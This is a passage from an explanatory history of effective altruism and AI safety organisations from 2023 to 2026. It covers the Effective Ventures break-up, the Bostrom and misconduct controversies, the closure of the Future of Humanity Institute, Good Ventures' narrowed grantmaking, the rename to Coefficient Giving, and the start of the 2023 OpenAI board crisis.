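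Sharing a legal entity can add a lot of risk, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that each of twelve projects has a 2% chance every year of a disaster that sinks whatever legal entity it belongs to. Each project's annual chance of ruin is 2% if it has its own entity, but about 22% (1 − 0.98¹²) if all twelve share one, because a disaster in any project would sink them all. Real projects would survive most lawsuits, so the true figures are much lower, but the ratio explains why a group working on AI governance might not want to share a legal entity with a conference venue.

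The break-up removed the legal link between the projects, but it doesn't protect them from losing a donor they share. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) still lists overdependence on a single funder among the risks to the movement.

The projects also lost the services they had shared. Each now needs its own finance, legal and personnel staff or has to buy in those services, which is hardest for the smallest projects. Each also needs its own trustees, and Robinson had found it very difficult to recruit enough for even two boards. In return, each project gets trustees who focus only on it. Robinson still sees a need for a fiscal sponsor for new projects, but thinks starting a new one would be better than repairing Effective Ventures.

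Giving What We Can left Effective Ventures in August 2024 and soon reported that it could process donations faster. 80,000 Hours left in April 2025 and became two British organisations with separate boards, a nonprofit that runs its services and a charity that handles donations (80,000 Hours, 2025). The Centre for the Governance of AI and Longview had already left.

CEA merged with EA Funds in July 2025. In early 2026 it was the last project still inside Effective Ventures, and it hoped to leave by the middle of the year. It had expanded its operations team from 5 people to 16 during 2025 to replace the services it had shared with other projects. The Long-Term Future Fund was in maintenance mode until CEA could hire someone to run it full time.

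## Misconduct reports and the move away from the effective altruism label, 2023–2025

While lawyers were still settling with the FTX estate, the press began publishing a series of stories about alleged misconduct by people in the movement. Some of the accused had authority in AI safety. Others only had social ties to people who worked in it, and the headlines didn't always make the difference clear.

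### What happened

In 1996 Nick Bostrom, then 23, sent an email to a mailing list for transhumanists, who want to radically improve human biology. He claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people, said he liked the bluntness of the sentence, and used a racial slur to describe how others would hear it. He later founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought AI risk to a wide readership. Émile Torres, a longtermist turned critic, found the email. Bostrom heard that it was about to come out and published it himself on 9 January 2023, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

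In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom called the message disgusting and said he had apologised for it within 24 hours of sending it. He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrients and healthcare sometimes led to differences in cognitive capacity. He said that whether genes also contributed to differences between groups was outside his expertise, and he left the question to others. Many readers had wanted him to reject the genetic explanation. He also described which uses of genetic screening he supported, which some found odd in an apology. Three days later the Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words". Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and in August told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

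In February 2023 TIME magazine reported the accounts of seven women who described sexual harassment, coercion or assault by men in effective altruism's social and professional circles. The magazine didn't name most of the men, so outsiders couldn't check most of the accounts. One concerned an influential figure's behaviour towards a woman he was hosting. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a trustee of Effective Ventures' British charity, soon said he was the man, apologised and resigned. A law firm hired by the two Effective Ventures boards found further evidence of misconduct. Julia Wise of CEA's community health team, which handles complaints, had known about the incident since 2021 and said publicly that she had made mistakes in dealing with it.

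The dispute over Nonlinear, a small organisation that helped people start AI safety projects, was harder to settle. In September 2023 Ben Pace of Lightcone published complaints from two former employees. They alleged that Nonlinear's founders, Emerson Spartz and Kat Woods, had paid them very little, kept them dependent while everyone lived and travelled together, and tried to frighten them out of talking. Before Pace published, the founders had asked him for another week to gather evidence and had threatened to sue. In December they published a very long reply, denying most of the claims and arguing that travel, rent and food had made up much of the employees' pay. Some readers then criticised Pace for not waiting. No court or outside investigator examined the evidence, so people had to judge the two sides' screenshots for themselves.

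In June 2024 The Guardian reported that speakers and guests at Manifest, a conference about prediction markets at Lightcone's venue in Berkeley, included people who had promoted racist or eugenic ideas. The organisers replied that they had invited people for their interest in forecasting and did not endorse all their opinions. Attendees disagreed about whether the invitations showed open-mindedness. Manifest was neither an AI safety event nor an official effective altruism one, but many people from both communities attended.

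The most violent case had the weakest link to AI safety. In January 2025 someone stabbed a landlord to death in Vallejo, California, and three days later a US Border Patrol agent died in a shootout in Vermont. Prosecutors charged two people linked to a tiny group that newspapers called the Zizians, after the pseudonym of its central figure, a blogger. The defendant in Vermont pleaded not guilty. Members of the group had fallen out with the rationalist community years earlier, and in 2019 police arrested several of them for a protest outside a rationalist retreat. Better complaint handling in 2025 could hardly have restrained people who had already left, but journalists still explained the group by describing rationalists and their fear of AI.

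### Changes to complaint handling

In the Cotton-Barratt case, a complaint about a trustee had reached a staff member, but the boards had not acted on it. The revised misconduct rules, which covered CEA because it was still part of Effective Ventures, addressed this by naming more people who could receive complaints and specifying which kinds of case staff must escalate. The second change matters more because it takes the decision to escalate away from a person who may know and like the accused.

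Effective Ventures also made staff report personal relationships that affected hiring, grants or management, whether within one project or between two. The rule was sensible for a movement whose members often worked, lived and dated within one small network. But there were still separate policies for misconduct, harassment and grievances, and someone nervous about coming forward might not know which applied.

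These rules governed employees, but much of what TIME described happened at parties, in shared houses or between people who worked for different organisations, and Nonlinear and Manifest had nothing to do with Effective Ventures. CEA could bar someone from its conferences or warn other groups, but it couldn't make a witness cooperate or order anyone to pay wages. In the Nonlinear dispute, Pace and his colleagues spent months doing work that an employment tribunal would normally do, without a tribunal's power to demand documents or its duty to hear both sides before ruling. An independent investigator whom small AI safety organisations agreed in advance to accept might have served both parties better. The investigator would also have had to reject weak complaints. Effective Ventures' managers had already received some from outsiders that looked unfounded or made in bad faith.

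### Did scandal close the Future of Humanity Institute?

On 16 April 2024 Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute after 19 years. The institute had been one of the first places to treat AI risk as an academic subject, and its alumni worked at leading AI companies, in government and at other safety organisations. Its director had been at the centre of a racism scandal 15 months earlier, so the closure may appear to be Oxford's way of distancing itself from the scandal.

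The Future of Humanity Institute's (FHI) quarrel with Oxford was much older than the scandal. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, its home within the university. The faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring in 2020, more than two years before the email came out. A person Oxford consulted in a review of FHI's place in the university said the review also came before the scandal.

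Anders Sandberg, one of the institute's earliest researchers, describes a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). The staff invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had approved it. During the first wave of COVID-19, a team led by Jan Kulveit wanted to expand its forecasts to the whole world, and a philanthropist offered to pay. The university found the grant too difficult to administer, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, so the expansion never happened.

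The faculty also complained that FHI staff travelled without risk assessments, used Gmail instead of the university's email, and once forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a guest, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill. These were small matters, but Ough quotes former staff member Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". FHI had outgrown the faculty and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers. The faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI cared more about new ideas that might affect the world.

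Some of the blame fell on Bostrom's management. Cotton-Barratt, who had created FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021, 18 months before his own misconduct became public. His resignation letter praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his research ahead of relations with the university. The letter somehow reached the faculty. Bostrom thought it was well meant, but said it "set us back administratively by about a year". Sandberg also concedes that the institute invested too little in university politics and failed to change its loose structure as it grew.

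The hiring freeze did more damage at FHI than it would have at an ordinary department, because FHI gave people contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30% of them. If all of its roughly 40 staff at the peak had been on three-year contracts, 30% had stayed on and nobody new had arrived, 12 would have been left after three years without any dismissals. In practice the university allowed occasional exceptions, but by June 2022 the headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. FHI had money to hire more people. Open Philanthropy had granted it £13.3 million in 2018, the faculty's largest donation up to then, and much of it remained unspent because FHI could not hire.

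The scandal also kept Bostrom from contacting his colleagues or doing any work for the institute for seven months in 2023. The university would not discuss FHI's future with his staff, because that was the director's business. Jonas Sandbrink, the last full-time researcher on the biosecurity team, resigned and criticised Bostrom's attitude to social justice. Around this time, senior staff considered several ways to save the institute, including hiring a chief executive to take over its management, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty and leaving the university, but none of the plans worked. In late 2023, a few months after clearing Bostrom, the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts.

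Bostrom asked whether the email had influenced the closure, and says the university told him it had not. The reason given was Oxford's lack of administrative capacity to manage FHI. Oxford has not contradicted him, though a university that had just cleared a professor would have been reluctant to admit closing his institute over the same offence. Its public statement, which appears in the LessWrong discussion *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, offered thanks but no explanation. The faculty's chair declined to be interviewed, so nearly all the detail comes from FHI's side. FHI staff believed that the faculty had sabotaged the move to physics, but nobody has produced proof.

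The Global Priorities Institute, founded in 2018 in the same faculty, is a rough comparison. It studied similar questions in a more conventional academic style, and in 2024 Ough cited it as proof that such an institute could survive in that faculty. The institute closed in July 2025 and gave no reason on its website. It had no scandal like Bostrom's, so its closure suggests that such an institute could fail at Oxford without one. But it too had close ties to effective altruism, with MacAskill among its researchers, and a general distaste for the movement could have hurt both institutes.

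The administrative quarrel was probably enough to close FHI on its own, and the email probably made a rescue less likely. Both were reasons to have someone else run the institute and let Bostrom do research. Staff had discussed this change, and an anonymous poster on the Effective Altruism Forum recommended it in 2023. If FHI had tried it in 2019, when it was still hiring, it might have repaired relations with the faculty.

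### Dropping the name

Many people quietly stopped calling themselves effective altruists in response to the events of these years, including 31% of members in Rethink Priorities' follow-up survey. Scandal was only one of several reasons for AI safety groups to do the same.

Student groups show that the motives were mixed. *AI Safety University Organizing*, a guide drawn from the organisers of 13 such groups, reports that their number worldwide grew from almost none to about 70 within a few years. Many began inside effective altruism groups. *AI safety field building vs EA CB* is by a former leader of Stanford's effective altruism group who then helped set up AI safety groups in Boston and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After months of that work, the writer concluded that building the AI safety field generally did more good than building the effective altruism movement, for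 people who could do either well. This reasoning about how organisers should spend their time would have made sense even if FTX had not failed.

Another organiser worried that the new AI safety groups might displace effective altruism groups, just as the student groups for 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can had mostly vanished once effective altruism groups arrived. If that happened, AI safety would lose a place to recruit people who had not yet thought about AI. Effective altruism groups had also lasted for years, while the successful AI safety groups were about a year old, unusually well funded and based at top universities.

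Research institutes also had practical reasons to separate. Most of FHI's AI governance team moved to the Centre for the Governance of AI, partly because of Oxford's hiring freeze, and the move didn't require anyone to renounce effective altruism. Open Philanthropy's change of name in November 2025 is a clearer signal of a move away from effective altruism.

Anthropic's leaders changed where they worked and also distanced themselves from the effective altruism label. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, was an early signatory of the Giving What We Can pledge. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report, calls him a key figure in the movement's early days who now distances himself from it. In 2025 his sister Daniela, the company's president, told Wired that she didn't identify with the term and said, "My impression is that it's a bit of an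 outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, told Wired that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but "it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this was not fully candid. Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy, who had joined Anthropic that January. Other readers saw it as ordinary reputation management after FTX by people who shared some of the movement's principles but had never wanted to join a community. Askell's statement may also be fair, since a company can employ many effective altruists without organising itself around their ideas. But it is hard to believe that someone so close to Karnofsky thought of effective altruism mainly as an old term.

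### For and against keeping a distance

The best argument for distance from effective altruism is that people can work on AI safety without belonging to the movement. An engineer who wants to stop an AI system from deceiving its users needn't hold any view about malaria nets or the moral weight of future generations, and shouldn't have to answer for Bankman-Fried. The student organiser's case for building the field directly supports the same conclusion. Even Zachary Robinson, who runs CEA, told AFP that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety", and pointed out that global health receives much more of the movement's money. Distance also protects people who did nothing wrong, because the experiments on betrayed trust found that distrust tends to spread to others who share a group's name.

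Matt Reardon argued against this distancing in *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma* (2025). Prominent people with obvious ties to effective altruism had begun calling themselves only "adjacent" to it, which he thought looked evasive and owed more to the shock of FTX than to any change of belief. Outsiders can look up old pledges, grants and marriages in minutes. A denial they can easily disprove may do more harm than the association itself, particularly for a company that asks the public to trust its reports about its own models.

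MacAskill argued in an October 2025 essay that effective altruists should make the arrival of very capable AI a central concern, rather than treat AI safety as a field that had become independent of their movement. He wanted them to work on questions that few others were studying, such as whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration. He also warned against letting fear of bad publicity determine what people said. His argument requires effective altruism to stay visible in AI, since a movement whose members hide their connection can't easily attract others to neglected problems. He also had a personal stake in the name's survival because he had helped build it.

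When people drop a label, they also make things harder for those who keep it. Suppose 100 people use a label and five of them have disgraced it. If 31 of the others drop it, the five make up 7% of those who remain instead of 5%. That increase is small, but the people with the most to lose from the label are often well known, so their leaving changes what the public sees much more than the increase would suggest. Each departure then gives other respectable people slightly more reason to leave.

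Disavowing effective altruism did little to protect Anthropic from determined opponents. When the Trump administration attacked the movement in 2026, eNCA still listed the family ties between the company's leaders and effective altruism. Robinson saw the attention as a chance to open up rather than retreat, because people were now curious. That view is compatible with treating AI safety as a separate field. Anthropic could have described its founders' history plainly and explained that nobody needed to share it to work there.

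## How the largest funder narrowed what it would support, 2023–2025

A funder that wants distance from a community usually has to stop funding some of its work, whereas Anthropic's leaders could stop calling themselves effective altruists without changing what they did. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy was by far the largest funder of work on catastrophic risk, and most of its money still came from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures. In 2024 the couple decided to support fewer kinds of work, and some of the grantees they dropped had no comparable donor.

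Moskovitz more or less admitted that he had turned down good work because of the trouble it might bring, in a long argument on the Effective Altruism Forum with the people his decision had hurt.

### A castle and two busier donors

Alexander Berger became Open Philanthropy's sole chief executive in 2023. The following March, *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) set out a plan to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, partly because FTX had collapsed. Open Philanthropy assumes that when a field's funding halves, the next dollar does twice as much good. It had expected FTX's Future Fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. Without that money, it estimated that its own extra dollars would do more than twice as much good as before.

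The plan kept the higher funding bar that Open Philanthropy had set after FTX's collapse, because Berger wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of the years before it. Tuna and Moskovitz were also taking a closer interest, so some decisions that staff would recently have made alone would now reflect the couple's views.

Berger also regretted Open Philanthropy's grant to Effective Ventures to buy Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford. He had thought the purchase posed no major risk to Open Philanthropy and that it wasn't his place to object. Critics then made the "effective altruist castle" a symbol of hypocrisy, which hurt many people who had nothing to do with the purchase. Open Philanthropy eventually asked Effective Ventures to sell the house. Berger still wanted to make big bets that could fail embarrassingly, but he meant to be stricter about anything that might look extravagant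 and damage a wider community.

That was a sensible lesson to draw from the manor house, because its luxury embarrassed people and conferences can meet elsewhere. It is harder to apply to research, where an odd-sounding subject may have no ordinary substitute.

### What Good Ventures dropped

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It would not close any whole programme and expected to keep increasing its giving in the areas it already funded, but it no longer planned to enter new causes in the near term. It said that rapid expansion had "stretched us too thin" and that its leaders wanted fewer strategies, ones they believed in and had time for. Good Ventures told the affected grantees that the decision didn't reflect the value of their work, and conceded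 that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities. It took sole responsibility for the decision, saying that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made it.

Open Philanthropy gave more than $750 million in 2023, so the cuts probably came to less than $40 million a year. That is a small share of the funder's giving, but it could be most of a new field's income.

Good Ventures didn't publish a list of what it was leaving. Grantees and Forum readers pieced one together, and an update from Berger in October 2025 filled in more of it:

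| Area | In 2024 | From October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds: whether AI systems could matter morally | Declined to start funding it | Open to grants |
| Right-of-centre AI policy work | Closed to at least some of it | Open to a wider range, case by case |
| Long-range strategy and futurism | Closed to at least some of it | Open to a wider range, case by case |
| Rationalist community projects | Stopped or excluded many | No change announced |
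| Insects, shrimp and wild animals | Stopped | No change announced |

Berger explained that the animal cuts did not reduce the budget for farm animals, because the money moved to other work in the same programme. But they hit some groups hard. Rethink Priorities, which had run the surveys of effective altruists after FTX, had relied on Good Ventures for much of its recent work on invertebrates and wild animals. Another foundation, the Navigation Fund, agreed to fund Rethink's insect work through 2026, but a few months after the announcement Rethink's other invertebrate and wild animal projects had no secure funding.

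Good Ventures hoped that other donors would take over some of what it had dropped. Berger invited donors to get in touch about digital minds but named none of the other areas, so they had to work out for themselves where the other gaps were. He apologised to the grantees for the surprise and said that relying heavily on one funder was a structural risk, especially for work on catastrophic risk.

### Moskovitz's reasons

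Moskovitz said that he spent some energy on nearly every area Good Ventures funded, and that he found this harder when he lacked conviction. Good Ventures ran short of attention, energy and political influence much sooner than money. While it was expanding, its leaders had assumed that these were almost unlimited, as its capital had seemed to be. For a long time he had deferred to others on what to fund, until "it became too much".

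For example, he said that Good Ventures' involvement in national politics made him anxious about retribution, but he put up with the stress because he was convinced that the work was worth it. He had thought about insect welfare for a long time and still wasn't convinced that the money would do more good there than for chickens, cows or pigs, so he preferred to let someone who felt strongly about insects take over. In general, Good Ventures cut funding where his conviction was low and the potential for trouble was high.

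Moskovitz also felt responsible for what grantees did, whoever had chosen them. Many people in San Francisco disliked him because they thought he had supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, though he hadn't voted for Boudin. In 2019, Good Ventures had made a grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported Boudin, and a public statement explaining this helped only a little. Moskovitz once suggested giving a lump sum to an independent body that would make its own grants, so that Good Ventures could disclaim the body's choices. His team told him that critics wouldn't accept the excuse.

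Some of Moskovitz's objections were matters of conscience. He didn't want to discover that he had funded a platform for someone he loathed. He didn't name the event, but one reader wondered whether he meant Manifest, a forecasting conference whose guest list had just caused controversy. One of its organisers said that Manifest had never received money from Open Philanthropy, though Lightcone, which ran the venue, had. Moskovitz blamed the rationalists' habit of "decoupling", which means judging a claim separately from the character and associations of the person making it. He thought this habit made room for people with repugnant views. He wrote that he couldn't control the community's norms but could decide whether to fund them.

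Moskovitz disliked the phrase "PR risk" as a summary of the cuts. He at first broadly agreed when Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, guessed that they concerned things that might hurt the couple's reputation or were "weird" in ways that might cause them further problems. When readers remembered only the part about reputation, Moskovitz withdrew his agreement. He also said that the harm extended to the wider movement. Research on digital minds, for example, might lead people to think that AI safety is about machines becoming conscious and turning on us, as in the Terminator films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways.

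He would rather "leave potential value on the table" than remain responsible for the rationalist community, even if supporting it seemed to do good on balance.

Concern for reputation explains only some of the cuts. Moskovitz was following his conscience when he refused to pay for a speaker he despised, and he may have lacked the time to decide about insects. Reputation was a much clearer factor in his refusal to fund work on digital minds. The work would have cost little, and he thought it was valuable and that digital minds might deserve moral concern. He still wanted another donor to pay for it, partly because of what the public might think.

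### Habryka's objections

Habryka's first complaint was that Good Ventures had blacklisted certain methods, associations and conclusions but described this as choosing fewer causes. Lightcone could no longer get a grant, even though its projects, which include the website LessWrong, served thousands of people working on AI safety, a cause that Good Ventures still supported.

Moskovitz conceded much of this. He said that Good Ventures had first tried to remove problem grants one at a time, but his impressions when a grant came up didn't predict well enough which ones he would later regret. He couldn't know every grantee, and he had disagreed with Open Philanthropy's judgement too often to rely on it, so he resorted to "broad strokes" instead. Habryka thought this was extreme and wanted Open Philanthropy, or Moskovitz if he had time, to judge Lightcone by its effect on AI risk.

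Habryka also said, in an interview for Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), that Open Philanthropy could no longer fund a project just because it was good and unlikely to cause embarrassment. The project had to be obviously safe, he said, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

Suppose, as an invented example, that staff receive 100 good proposals and the donors would object to ten of them. Staff can see that 60 are safe but aren't sure about the other 40. If they can ask the donors about each doubtful proposal, they fund 90. If they can't ask and want to avoid all ten objections, they fund only 60, and the donors never learn about 30 projects they would have been happy to support.

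The interview was one-sided, since Open Philanthropy declined to have anyone record a reply and instead sent a written response, which the hosts read out. Habryka also had a grievance because Lightcone had lost its grants. But Moskovitz accepted Habryka's account of how staff felt, and wrote that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he hadn't intended it and would try to reduce it. Moskovitz had no reason to exaggerate the effect, so it probably existed, though nobody has measured its size.

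Open Philanthropy's own replies were more guarded. Berger pointed out that every grant had always needed approval, so staff had never been able to make grants entirely at their own discretion. One critic called the change "huge" and predicted that a survey would find staff unable to make a "non-trivial" share of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed with "non-trivial" but thought that whether the change was "huge" was a matter of judgement.

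It was harder to tell at the time whether Open Philanthropy avoided conservative groups. Habryka said it was very hesitant to fund anything in American politics that looked right-wing. A senior figure in the movement replied "This is false" but gave no evidence. Others offered weak counterexamples, including a Norwegian think tank and a 2021 grant to a criminal justice project of the American Conservative Union, made well before the cuts. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker tried to correct what he saw as misconceptions about what his team would fund. A reader noticed that he hadn't mentioned Good Ventures in connection with right-of-centre policy work, and wondered whether Good Ventures was closed to it.

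Berger later said that Good Ventures was "now open" to a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy, which suggests that Habryka had been at least partly right. The restriction was badly timed, because the Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress in November 2024, and a funder that wants safety laws needs people the governing party will listen to.

### Do strange ideas attract donors or repel them?

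Habryka and Moskovitz also disagreed about why the movement had so few large donors. Habryka argued that people such as Jaan Tallinn and the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb had come to AI safety through its odder institutions, including the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and LessWrong, and that fewer such donors would appear if Good Ventures stopped supporting places like these. Moskovitz had seen the movement become less appealing to other funders and thought its fringe subjects were part of the reason. He doubted that Open Philanthropy's support for those institutions had been needed to attract the three donors, and suspected that a different movement could have built a much larger coalition.

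Later events don't settle the argument. Open Philanthropy attracted many more outside donors, directing over $100 million of their money in 2024 and over $200 million in 2025. But its two large joint funds were for lead poisoning and economic growth. They show that donors like Open Philanthropy's methods when it applies them to respectable subjects, but are little evidence of who would pay for AI safety. Habryka's three examples are real donors to the field, but we can't tell from them how many others the same ideas put off.

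Habryka and Moskovitz agreed that the field needed more donors. Habryka said that Open Philanthropy had discouraged his earlier attempts to find some, including Lightspeed Grants, a project to help new funders give money away. After six months of delay, it had told him that it would fund only LessWrong. One commenter thought it natural for Tallinn, who already paid for some of Habryka's grantmaking work, to fund such projects himself. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear about the discouragement and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time. He had thought, when FTX's money arrived, that the field was finally gaining several large donors.

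Berger hoped new donors would pay for the excluded areas through Open Philanthropy. Habryka advised against it, because staff might still avoid whatever Moskovitz disliked, and outsiders would still hold him responsible. Moskovitz replied that a separate foundation hadn't protected him either, since people who knew nothing about his work had lumped him in with Bankman-Fried. He thought more donors would make Open Philanthropy more independent of him, because his influence came from being the only source of money for unusual work. He said he would be happy to leave Open Philanthropy's board.

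### Testing the refusal to fund digital minds

The model of blame weighs a project's expected benefit, pB, against its expected embarrassment, qC. Moskovitz's argument adds a third quantity, the attention A that the donor has to spend even if nothing goes wrong. The project then passes only if

pB > qC + A.

Suppose research on digital minds has an expected benefit of 10 and an expected embarrassment of 5, so it passes the original test. If understanding and defending it would take attention worth 6, the total downside is 11, and Good Ventures is right to refuse. Another donor who already knew and cared about the subject might need attention worth only 2, which would make the total downside 7, and the work should go ahead.

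Asking someone else to pay therefore makes much more sense if the problem is attention rather than embarrassment, because Moskovitz thought the embarrassment would fall on the whole movement. A journalist mocking AI safety for worrying about robots' feelings wouldn't care who had paid for the research. One commenter suggested that new donors might be even less careful about publicity than Good Ventures. Moskovitz's reply was again about attention: more donors would share the work of persuading and defending.

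The embarrassment also seems to have been smaller than he feared. A commenter who looked up hostile press coverage found only passing remarks about digital minds. Most of the coverage was about FTX or AI risk in general, and Good Ventures kept funding work on AI risk. Another commenter had described the idea to well-educated friends, many of whom thought it a strange use of money. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that the subject could have drawn more criticism if it had become better known.

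The decision depends mostly on A, which outsiders can't measure. One critic remarked that billionaires buy yachts without explaining themselves, and thought Moskovitz could give money away in the same spirit. The Boudin affair suggests otherwise, at least where politics is involved. But much of the attention he wanted to save went on arguments within the movement. He said the "attack surface" he hoped to reduce meant attacks from effective altruists, who were filling his private messages with disputes about where he had drawn the line. Critics' demands for his reasons made him less willing to give them, and he planned to explain less in future.

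On 1 October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures was open to grants on digital minds after all. He gave no reason for the change. He said it was not a huge update in practice, because Open Philanthropy was working with more donors and could often find money for good projects that didn't suit Good Ventures. Research on digital minds had gone more than a year without the field's main funder, while AI systems were improving quickly.

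### Slow for other reasons

Open Philanthropy also gave less to mainstream AI safety research than it later thought it should have. Technical research, such as studying how AI models work inside or testing them for dangerous abilities, had upset nobody. Yet Open Philanthropy committed only about $50 million to it in 2024, according to its *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. Berger wrote there that this was "too slow" and that his team was now "playing catchup".

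The problems he described do not seem to have come from a reaction to scandal. He explained that Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire senior people and had been disappointed by the technical research it had funded before. It had also been slow to see that better AI models made experiments more useful by letting researchers test predictions that had once been guesses. It had recognised early that AI companies' models needed protection from theft, but had made nobody specifically responsible for that work.

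The funder had been slow elsewhere too. In the March 2024 review, Berger described how Open Philanthropy identified lead poisoning as a possible cause in 2019 and commissioned a report published in 2021. It then made only three grants over the next two and a half years before beginning in earnest. Each delay had seemed reasonable because there was always more to find out. On catastrophic risks, its grants grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while its staff only doubled. A shortage of people to read applications probably explains some of what grantees took for fear of embarrassment.

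Open Philanthropy then quickly expanded its funding for technical research. In early 2025 it invited proposals for at least $40 million in grants and simplified its approval process. Its spending on technical safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The $111 million increase was probably about three times the annual value of all the work Good Ventures had dropped in 2024, across all its causes. So the cuts did not reduce total funding for AI safety. But technical research can't do the work of a conservative policy group or determine what people might owe to an AI system.

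Tuna still defended risk-taking in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview published in 2026. She called the freedom to take risks one of philanthropy's most underused advantages and said that many of the couple's bets would fail. She also stressed trusting expert grantmakers, which is hard to reconcile with Moskovitz's remark that he didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough. Their views on risk are easier to reconcile, because a failed experiment costs money, which they have plenty of, while a grant that offends people takes up their attention and loses them goodwill. After 2024 the couple seem to have been as willing as ever to lose money, but much less willing to spend time defending grants they didn't believe in.

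In the 2026 letter, Berger warned that directing more money for more donors would tempt the funder to become more cautious, and he wanted it to keep making occasional bets that seem weird. Coefficient Giving says its communications team's job includes advising grantmakers on the risks of potential grants. This would solve the problem Habryka described if the team can quickly tell a nervous grantmaker that an unusual project is fine, but would make it worse if the advice mostly adds reasons to refuse.

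Berger also warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. Good Ventures was eager to give faster, but its advisers' time limited what it could do. Staff had to choose between giving existing grantees more money and helping to start new organisations, which takes far more work per dollar at first but could let the field use more money later.

### Why Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving

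Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The main reason, according to its *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), was that it now advised many donors, while outsiders still thought of it as another name for Good Ventures. People also confused it with better-known organisations. A coefficient multiplies whatever stands next to it, as the funder hopes to multiply the effect of donations, and the word contains "efficient". Tuna told Stanford that the change was Berger's decision.

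A second reason was that "open" had partly stood for unusual transparency. In its early years, Open Philanthropy published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert and wrote candidly about the possible drawbacks of people it had hired. This became harder to keep up as it grew, and by 2025 it no longer regarded transparency as its defining feature. It replaced its central grants database with selected grants on each fund's page. The change makes it harder for outsiders to notice when the funder stops supporting a subject without announcing it, though other donors may not want their gifts in a public list.

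Neither announcement gives distance from effective altruism as a reason for the name change. Readers who suspected this motive had some grounds, because in March 2024 Berger had written that he wanted "a little more independence" from a community and brand that Open Philanthropy couldn't control and didn't want to. But the old name hadn't mentioned effective altruism either, so changing it did little to hide the connection.

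The more important change is that each of the former programmes is now a fund that other donors can join (Coefficient Giving, 2025). This could eventually make Moskovitz one important donor among several, as he had asked to be in his argument with Habryka. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. In 2025 they supplied roughly a fifth, over $200 million of more than $1 billion, so what Coefficient Giving could fund still depended mostly on Good Ventures' preferences.

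## OpenAI and the loss of trust in company self-government, 2023–2026

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended its largest early grant for AI safety, $30 million over three years, to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory trying to build very capable AI. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected to gain more from the partnership than from what the money would buy. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky would visit about once a week, help oversee safety and governance, and argue for alignment research.

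The strategy was to influence the company from inside. Safety-minded directors could restrain its leaders, and safety-minded staff could do the research and object when something looked dangerous. There were also personal ties. The grant page disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy, shared a house with Karnofsky, who was then engaged to Daniela Amodei.

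OpenAI's legal structure made the plan look stronger than it would have at an ordinary company. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, but its nonprofit board still controlled the business and owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors. In 2021 Karnofsky left the board and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and then at CSET, joined it.

### The board fires Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed the president, Greg Brockman, as chairman. It said Altman had not been consistently candid with the directors, but gave no examples.

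Four people made the decision: Toner, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, the board had tilted away from business interests when LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman left that March.

More than 90% of the staff threatened to quit, according to OODA Loop, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered Altman a job. Staff had money at stake as well as loyalty to Altman, because the firing derailed a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at $86 billion. On 21 November OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and Toner and McCauley left the board. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but the staff who built OpenAI's models could have followed him to Microsoft within days.

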